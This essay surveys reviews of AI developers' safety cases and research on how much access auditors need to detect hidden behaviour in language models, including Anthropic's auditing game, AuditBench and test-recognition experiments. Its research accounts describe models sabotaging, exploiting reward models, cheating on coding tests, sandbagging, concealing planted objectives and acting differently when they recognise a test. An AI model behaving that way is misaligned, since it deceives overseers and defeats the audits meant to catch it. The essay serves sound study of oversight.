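CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' threshold for "severe harm". DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set their own threshold at a loss of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events show that ordinary controls can fail to stop a single damaging change. But both were accidents, so they don't show that an employee who wanted to cause severe harm could do so without stealth.

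The reviewers then made their own list of ways a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, some of which need neither stealth nor situational awareness. For example, an employee might mistakenly give a model far more access than its task requires. Staff might also rely on a model so heavily that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to supervise, which is dangerous even if the model has no bad aims. In other cases, the model's surroundings could supply what it lacks. For example, its instructions or stored memory might contain information about the company's systems.

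The case's top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and it does not mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this broad wording deliberately, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind. On that reading, some of the omitted hazards count against the claim. DeepMind could reply that these hazards lie outside a case about scheming, and another of its papers does treat mistakes as a separate category of risk. Either way, a decision-maker who read only the claim could easily believe that the case covered the omitted hazards.

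The limits of the system itself were also unclear. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment" but did not say whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers divided a typical deployed system into 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind mainly tested one of these, the language model.

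Even within that component, many of the tests overlapped. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests in all. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model failed at the tested behaviours, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They also note that safety engineers often want the probability of a severe failure to be about one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence through tests alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

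The review lists 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, and DeepMind had already identified half of them. For instance, DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might deliberately underperform in tests and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight. It considered the doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future, without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing them. Such disclosure should be routine, but BAE's handover of the Nimrod case suggests it is not. The reviewers identified the other ten defeaters, several of which concern the scope or the first premise.

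Some of the reviewers' criticisms may be too harsh. They applied the standard for a decision to deploy a dangerous system, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or only as research. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind lacked the analyses they wanted or hadn't published them. But the reviewers didn't need private information to see that hazards were missing. Many of their concerns were apparent when they first read the paper, and the more experienced reviewers noticed more of them.

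### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR had much closer contact with a developer for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The review examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to take harmful autonomous actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's report resembles a safety case, with general claims about the models and nine "risk pathways", such as a model planting flaws in software or poisoning the training data of its successors. METR read the unredacted report and internal documents and interviewed key employees. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company wrote that it largely agreed with METR's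 review and an internal one.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed eight sabotage pathways for Claude Opus 4.6. The only one not on its previous list was leaks that sabotage the developer. METR agreed both times that if every listed pathway carried little risk, the total risk of sabotage was low, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) identified two gaps in the scope.

The first was the assumption that no other major developer used Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. METR pointed out that Anthropic's argument that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research at other AI companies depended on this assumption, which Anthropic had stated in 2025 but left out in 2026. The second was a way for misaligned behaviour to spread. Anthropic argued that its staff would notice if text that made models misbehave passed between many copies of Claude. METR accepted this for internal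 use but not for customers' use, from which the behaviour might spread back into the company. Because Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to internal use, METR wrote, this threat "seems assumed away without being reasoned about". METR rated the gap as minor and dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report in March.

METR was more critical of a section on automated research in another Anthropic report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field (METR, 2026). METR objected that this argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with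 the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) doesn't cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic's report didn't.

Both teams found dangers or assumptions that the developers had left out. Barrett's team made its own list of hazards and questioned the boundaries of the whole case. METR worked through Anthropic's pathways and found narrower gaps, but it could ask more than two dozen questions and withdraw objections that the answers resolved. METR's gaps may be narrower because Anthropic's reports list more hazards than DeepMind's paper. Reviewers who begin with a developer's list may also find it harder to imagine what is missing, which is why Barrett and colleagues recommend doing an independent analysis first.

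In most cases, the developer still decides whether to have an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report but did not.

Nobody knows what share of missing hazards such reviews find, because a hazard that both the developer and the reviewers overlook goes unrecorded until it causes harm. Researchers could estimate the share by removing several known hazards, and every reference to them, from the safety case for a well-understood system and counting how many the reviewers find. Engineers similarly test inspectors on specimens with known cracks, and AI researchers test auditors on models with planted behaviours. The estimate would probably be too high for new AI systems, because reviewers of a familiar system can remember what went wrong with earlier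 systems of the same kind.

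## What auditors can detect at each level of access to an AI model

Auditors usually have to test an AI model to find a hidden failure, and the developer determines which tests they can run by deciding how much of the model they can see. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2024 about how much access an audit needs. Experiments from November 2026 suggest that this depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

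### Four kinds of access

The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" come from software testing and security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies them to AI and adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company built and uses a model.

| Access | What the auditor has | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Fixed sets of questions, handwritten attacks, automated searches for harmful prompts |
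| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | The tests above, plus attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | The tests above, plus attacks guided by gradients, changes to activations, study of internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Checks of data and methods, and tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

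A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, and auditors can use them to search for inputs that make a model fail. A developer can let auditors run white-box tests without letting them copy the weights, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box test, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box and reading a model's raw chain of thought as black-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator with grey-box access has a deployed system's logs and instructions but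 none of the model's internals. If an audit report describes access only as "grey-box", readers can't tell which tests the auditors could have run.

### Failures that black-box tests can miss

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests alone are too limited for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a failure with an unusual trigger, such as a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or pattern sets off. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, so they may credit the model with refusals that came from a filter. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

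Gradients make the search for failures much more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to find small changes that would make a vision system misread an image of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the image has 150,528 numbers. An auditor limited to queries could change one number at a time and compare the outputs, which would take 150,529 queries including one for the original image. An auditor with white-box access can calculate the effect of changing each number with a single backward calculation through the network.

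Text is harder to attack this way, because an auditor can't change a word slightly, as they can a colour. Auditors can instead alter the model's activations, where some failures are easier to trigger. If the model withstands these attacks, the auditor can be more confident about how badly it could behave. But an altered activation may not correspond to anything a user could type, so a failure the auditor finds this way might never occur in use.

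Black-box auditors can use some white-box methods indirectly. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack a model with public weights, then trying the same text on the closed models. Casper and colleagues cite this as evidence that white-box methods are strong. It also suggests that black-box access limits auditors less when a similar open model exists.

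The advantage of white-box access is clearer when an auditor wants evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of bias. A white-box auditor can train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do so, the model would be unlikely to tailor its answers to the user's politics. But an auditor can try only some classifiers, and one may fail because it was designed to detect the wrong pattern.

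Outside-the-box information helps auditors decide what to test. If auditors learn that a developer trained a model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, for instance, they know which biases to look for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how Facebook, around 2017, began weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. This unintentionally promoted emotional content, and posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who saw the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it.

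Such information can't replace tests of the finished model. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the training method and other choices. An auditor who has only the data can suspect a bias but usually can't determine how the model behaves.

### When black-box access is enough

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected Casper and colleagues' argument in her mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She thinks auditors should determine whether a system is harming people and leave finding the cause to the engineers who fix it. In her view, an audit that shows a healthcare algorithm treats Black patients badly has succeeded even if it can't explain why. She adds that auditors who were also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest, because they could gain by finding problems, or by finding only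 those they could fix.

O'Neil also denies that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. O'Neil's audits use all the historical data available on how a system treated real people. This is a strong answer for systems that make many similar decisions, such as hiring tools, because the auditor can measure the harm directly from the records. The disagreement is also partly about terminology, since records of real use usually have to come from the company, and Casper and colleagues might well call them outside-the-box information.

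Historical data have gaps too. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, normally using data from their actual use. Cen and Alur explain that the rules allow some of these data, such as particular periods, to be left out if the omission is disclosed. The rules also forbid auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex, so applicants who didn't state it are excluded from that part of the analysis. Past records also contain only harms that have already happened, which is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

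Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit because it provides evidence about the specific model that people will use. They compare it to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights could also inspect every component. Black-box tests also work on models with different designs and can cover situations that haven't yet arisen. But they reveal little about the developer's intentions or practices, so an auditor will often need more access.

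They wrote that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice. This claim now looks too strong, because it fails if the developer falsifies the answers it gives the auditor, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Models that recognise tests

In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on black-box results when assessing whether people could lose control of a model. The argument is based on the possibility that a deceptive model could recognise that it was being tested and behave well until its release.

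Evaluators who can read a model's chain of thought can look for remarks that it may be in a test. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to find out whether this belief affects its behaviour. When they removed such remarks, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, they inserted the remarks and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that recognising a test changed o3's behaviour. An auditor with ordinary black-box access could not have run either experiment.

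A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which found explicit signs of test recognition at a rate of 0.8% and signs in the activations alone at 6.5%. The second figure is less certain, because nobody can independently check what the model recognised, and some signs may be false alarms. When Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with test recognition in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. This is stronger evidence because it shows an effect on behaviour.

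Apollo recommends that outside evaluators receive at least raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning access and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company suppresses a model's ability to recognize tests during its own evaluations, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do the same. It also recommends giving them whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it evaluates models for AI companies. But equal access seems a reasonable default, because outsiders can't properly check a company's result if they can't repeat the test that produced it.

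Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that models always recognise tests and that this affects every black-box result. The experiments show this only for some models and behaviours. A model probably gains little by recognising a test of simple arithmetic, for example.

### Three proposed levels

Charnock and colleagues give companies and evaluators a more precise way to describe access. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combine them into three levels. They intend the levels partly to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access under an EU code of practice.

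| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, raw chains of thought, versions without safety training, the ability to switch off filters | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), outline of training data, details of safeguards | How the developer ran its own tests, settings used in deployment | Detailed contents of training data, full internal test reports |
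| Time | At least 20 working days | No minimum beyond AL1 | More than 20 working days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and possibly AL3 for a model whose release depends on the evaluation. They believe companies could already provide AL2, but companies sometimes provided less than AL1. For example, outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no outside evaluators had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

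Log-probabilities, one of the additions at AL2, can save an evaluator a great deal of sampling. They are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, a word or part of a word. The probability of a reply with T tokens is

P(reply) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where each p is the probability of a token given everything before it. If a model would produce a certain dangerous reply once in 100,000 attempts, an evaluator who could only sample would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer's system can score a reply that the evaluator supplies, one calculation gives the probability. But it applies only to that exact wording after that exact prompt, so it doesn't help with dangerous replies the evaluator hasn't thought of.

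Charnock and colleagues think one kind of access can only partly replace another. Deeper access can partly make up for limited time, since log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. But a backdoor would be very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who had all the training data. They based these judgements on published research, company practice and discussions with experts, and did not measure how many more flaws auditors find at each level.

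### Measuring the value of access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how access affects success at three auditing tasks. Sarah Cen had also co-written the 2024 defence of black-box access as a minimum. The experiments also varied data and computing power to find out whether more of one resource could make up for less of another.

The auditor in each experiment was a "probe", a small neural network that the researchers trained on examples with known answers. Neural networks calculate in stages called layers, and those between the input and the output are hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's final output. The next level added the numerical scores or probabilities behind that output, and later levels added activations from hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The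 researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor, and computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They trained 64 probes for every combination, varying the data and the random starting points, and scored them on examples not used in training.

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap in how a model treated two groups. For example, if a hiring tool recommends 50% of men and 40% of women, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

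Access made little difference because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor can estimate it by subtracting one group's rate from the other's, and the main source of error is the size of the sample. With m people in each group and true rates r₁ and r₂, the typical error (the standard error) is

√(r₁(1 − r₁)/m + r₂(1 − r₂)/m)

If both groups' rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.5 with two people per group and 0.1 with 50 per group. Looking inside the model doesn't increase the sample size. This supports O'Neil's view for audits of this kind, where large numbers of real decisions are more useful than the model's internals.

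The result for computing power is less informative because it depends on how the researchers built the probe. In the main version of the experiment, a probe with 100 queries had to process 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had only one artificial neuron per layer. A real auditor could instead subtract two averages, which takes very little computing power.

### Detecting falsified answers

In the second task, the auditor submits a query, and a dishonest developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer is the opposite of the true one. The probe has to classify each response as genuine or substituted. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and tested the probe on models that were not used to train it.

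They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false response than to a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two false responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the false response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

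A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. This is because an auditor can't tell whether a reported prediction is genuine without knowing how that particular model decides. If the auditor submits a loan application and the developer reports "approve", for example, the model's real answer could have been either "approve" or "deny".

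Internal information gave the probe something to compare with the query. On average across all amounts of data and computing power, the probe's score rose by 0.08 when it saw the number behind the prediction and by another 0.06 when it also saw the last hidden layer. Adding the middle layer made almost no difference, but adding the first raised the score by another 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer retains details of the input that later layers lose, which is plausible because the layers shrink from 32 units to 16 and then 8. If those details don't match the application that the auditor submitted, the response is probably false.

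These gains raise the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes probes with very little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the simulated developer chose substitutes that matched the real query roughly in the model's confidence. When the researchers left out this precaution, the substitutes tended to be borderline cases with scores near zero, and the score behind the prediction was enough for near-perfect detection. The simulated developer always handed over the substitute's real activations, but a more determined one might invent activations to match the query.

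An auditor with the weights might catch such a developer by running the query themselves and comparing the answers, provided the weights belonged to the deployed model. The experiment didn't include this option, so its highest level of access was well short of white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. A black-box auditor could also send the same query through an ordinary customer account, much like the "sock puppet" audits Cen and Alur describe, in which auditors impersonate users. The score of 0.50 therefore applies only to an auditor who has no independent way to check the answers.

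### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The largest, Alibaba's Qwen, has 72 billion weights. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. In each one, the model is told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

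The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Without hidden layers, a probe scored 0.90 even with 3,000 transcripts, slightly less than the 0.92 that a probe with one hidden layer reached with 100. The deeper layers added little, probably because each layer in these models adds to the output of the previous one, so the last layer still contains much of the earlier information. Making the probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

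The Mistral model was an exception. The probe's score on it kept rising as the probe saw deeper layers, and more data could make up for missing layers. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for 100 transcripts and one layer. A regulator that tested only one model before setting an access requirement could easily choose one that is wrong for another model.

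The experiment probably underestimates what a black-box auditor could do. All the lies were wrong answers to simple factual questions, so an auditor could have caught nearly all of them by looking up the facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The probe couldn't do that because it received only a compressed count of the words in each text. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources. Access to hidden layers is likely to be more valuable when the auditor can't check the facts, for example if a model lies about its own intentions.

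About half the replies in the experiment were lies. If a model rarely lied, even a detector with a very high AUROC could be impractical, because most of its warnings could be false alarms.

### New kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three kinds of lie absent from their training. In the first, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model picked a wrong answer from a list for such a user. In the third, the model misdescribed its own character. With the most data and access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

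This is probably because the probes had learned to recognise something other than lying. During training, every lie followed an instruction to deceive, so the model's activations may have reflected the instruction as well as the lie. Results from Meta's Llama, the only model with data on all three new kinds of lie, provide some support for this explanation. Its probes scored highest on the misdescriptions, where the model could also be under instructions to lie, with an average of 0.81. They scored 0.56 on false denials of knowledge and 0.49, no better than guessing, on wrong choices from a list.

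More access sometimes made the results worse. For wrong choices from a list, Llama's score was 0.57 with text and log-probabilities but 0.49 with all the hidden layers, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. Hidden layers contain far more numbers than the eight that summarised the log-probabilities, so the probe had more opportunity to learn details specific to its training examples. When the probe could see hidden layers, more transcripts also slightly lowered the average score on new lies. More access still helped in other cases, such as false denials of knowledge, where Qwen's score rose from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with full access.

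These results weaken part of Apollo's case for white-box access. Apollo expects developers to find it harder to train away signs of deception in a model's activations than in its text. That may be true, but the auditor also needs a probe that can recognise deception unlike its training examples, and most of these probes were poor at this. An auditor could train a probe on a wider variety of lies, but it would be hard to know whether the variety was sufficient. The results aren't direct evidence for or against Apollo's other proposals, such as letting evaluators suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

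In all three tasks, the auditor also knew what to look for and had labelled examples of it. An auditor searching for an unknown failure has neither advantage, and the evidence on whether more access helps such an auditor is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective while a team with only API access did not. But in *AuditBench* (2026), where an AI agent searched for behaviours that researchers had planted in models, the best black-box tools did better than the white-box ones.

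## Whether auditors find behaviour planted in a model

Nobody can count the failures that auditors miss in an ordinary model, so researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Auditors have missed many of these behaviours, sometimes even with access to the model's internals.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, which reports the results of a "blind auditing game". One group of researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model.

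The objective concerned reward models, which are AIs that score a language model's answers during training, in imitation of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude on AI-written documents that presented these errors as real, many citing a fictional Oxford study. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. The model began to exploit the other five too, along with new errors described in a prompt. It therefore seems to have learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, and not just 47 separate habits.

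The researchers also trained the model to hide this aim. One of the invented errors was that reward models penalize any answer that acknowledges the influence of flaws in training. The training also included questions designed to make the model reveal its aim.

Each team had to explain one odd behaviour, the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

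| Team | Access | Hours of work before finding the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | API only | Never found it in more than 70 | Failed, identifying under 15% of the behaviours |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the training texts that activate it most strongly. Team 1's only active member gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that the sentence activated. One of them led to the planted documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the main training dataset. Team 2 found the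 same kind of feature through a longer process.

Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team wrote openings that looked like the model's private notes on what not to mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and the team planned to search the training data for those terms. Just before running that search, it found the AI-written documents by searching for a fictional person's name that recurred in them.

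### What one failed team can show

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the game, says that access to the training data "proved crucial". The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 supports this. Team 3 had the weights but in practice used the model only as a black box, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the data. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of outside-the-box access than for that of white-box access. No team had the weights without the data, so nobody knows whether the weights alone would have been enough.

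Even for training data, the evidence that access matters is weak. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team, Team 4. Its members also came from outside Anthropic and may have been less familiar with the company's models. The three successes were not fully independent either. Anthropic had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but a researcher in New York found the documents before most of the team's members in California were awake. The organisers then split the team in two, so Team 1 became a separate team only because of this early success.

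Team 4 could in principle have solved the problem, because the model, when asked directly about the Oxford study, describes it and can list all 52 errors. But the team never learned about the study. It came close at times, for example when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Marks and colleagues think that without the data the team had too many possible explanations. It couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each odd habit directly, whereas a team with access could see that the data contained no examples of some habits.

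The winners also had unusually revealing data, because the planted documents stated the cause outright. After the game, the researchers ran an ordinary search for training texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and a planted document ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model. If an objective arose from thousands of examples that never mentioned it, data access would probably help much less. Sparse autoencoders might keep some advantage in that case, because when the model added chocolate to a recipe, its active features included some about reward-model errors, while a text search based on the recipe would find only more recipes.

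### The open replication

Outsiders couldn't experiment on Anthropic's model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used the same planted documents but a simpler method for the later training.

The copy reveals its planted behaviour less readily than the original. When Marks and colleagues had the original continue a third-person text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations revealed important information about the reward-model errors. When they had it write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% did. Neither method worked on the copy after it was trained against such disclosures. Anthropic had cut this part of the original's training short for technical reasons, so Team 4 may have had an easier model to audit than a black-box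 auditor would in future.

Sheshadri and colleagues still found a clue in the copy's activations, a feature that was active both when the model exploited the invented errors and when it read the planted documents. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary version of Llama, so an auditor might not need to train a new one for each model. But the researchers already knew the answer when they picked out the feature, which also responds to chemistry and other technical text. They did not run a game with the copy, so it is unclear whether a blind auditor would have recognised the clue.

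### AuditBench

*AuditBench* tests tools on many more targets. Its researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, to make 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. With one of these, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

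The researchers planted each behaviour by training models on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them only answers that gave nothing away or by also showing them confessions as examples to avoid. The second method worked better. According to the researchers' blog post on *AuditBench*, it reduced confessions from about 51% of test prompts to 2% in the models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% in those trained on conversations.

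The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most trials it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
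| Text completion with AI-generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with AI-generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with AI-generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. Steering changes the model's activations, here to make its answers more honest. The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but they need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window gives, so a developer could rule out all three by offering auditors only a chat window.

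Which tool helped depended on the behaviour. User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the models with the weaker concealment training, because those models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at the company. None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour. For a model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 audits by chat alone, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle, a second AI trained to describe activations in words. Two black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

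The target's training mattered even more. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in that group. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group but lowered it slightly in both groups with the stronger concealment training.

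These rates would leave considerable doubt after an audit that found nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour of this kind and somebody can reliably check the agent's guesses. If none of the guesses is right, the chance that the model has such a behaviour falls from 10% to 4.5% at the best tool's success rate, but only to 8% at the average rate for the hardest group. Allowing ten guesses also made the test easier. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

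Auditors do much better when the model hides nothing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person working with an automated auditor on three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. The pair identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models.

### Why good tools often didn't help

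AuditBench also checked whether each tool's output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often did not improve the agent's results.

One reason is that the agent used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the trials that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often made the model start its reply with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The best tools avoided this problem by having a second AI write many varied prompts and run them all.

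Some tools also distracted the agent. When steered towards honesty, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. When the agent could read Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often and missed behaviours that it usually found without them. For example, it found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits by chat alone, but in 37 with the transcripts.

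In other cases the agent saw the right evidence and misread it. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

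Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might make fewer of these mistakes. But even a stronger agent would need evidence, and most tools produced little useful evidence on the hardest models.

### How far access helps

AuditBench separates the effects of access and method better than Anthropic's game does, because the same agent tried every tool. Plain text completion did no better than chat, but having a second AI write the prompts raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points without any further access to the model. White-box tools raised it by less than seven points on average, even in the group where they worked best. For behaviours like these, an auditor with a chat window and some control over the input would probably gain more from better methods than from access to the weights.

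This is consistent with the result of Anthropic's game, because AuditBench's agent never had the training data. An auditor with access to the data can search a fixed set of documents instead of endless possible prompts, which helps most when one of those documents describes the cause of the behaviour.

Deeper access also doesn't guarantee success. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors looking for deliberate underperformance classified one of five models correctly at first, and two of five when they could also fine-tune the models.

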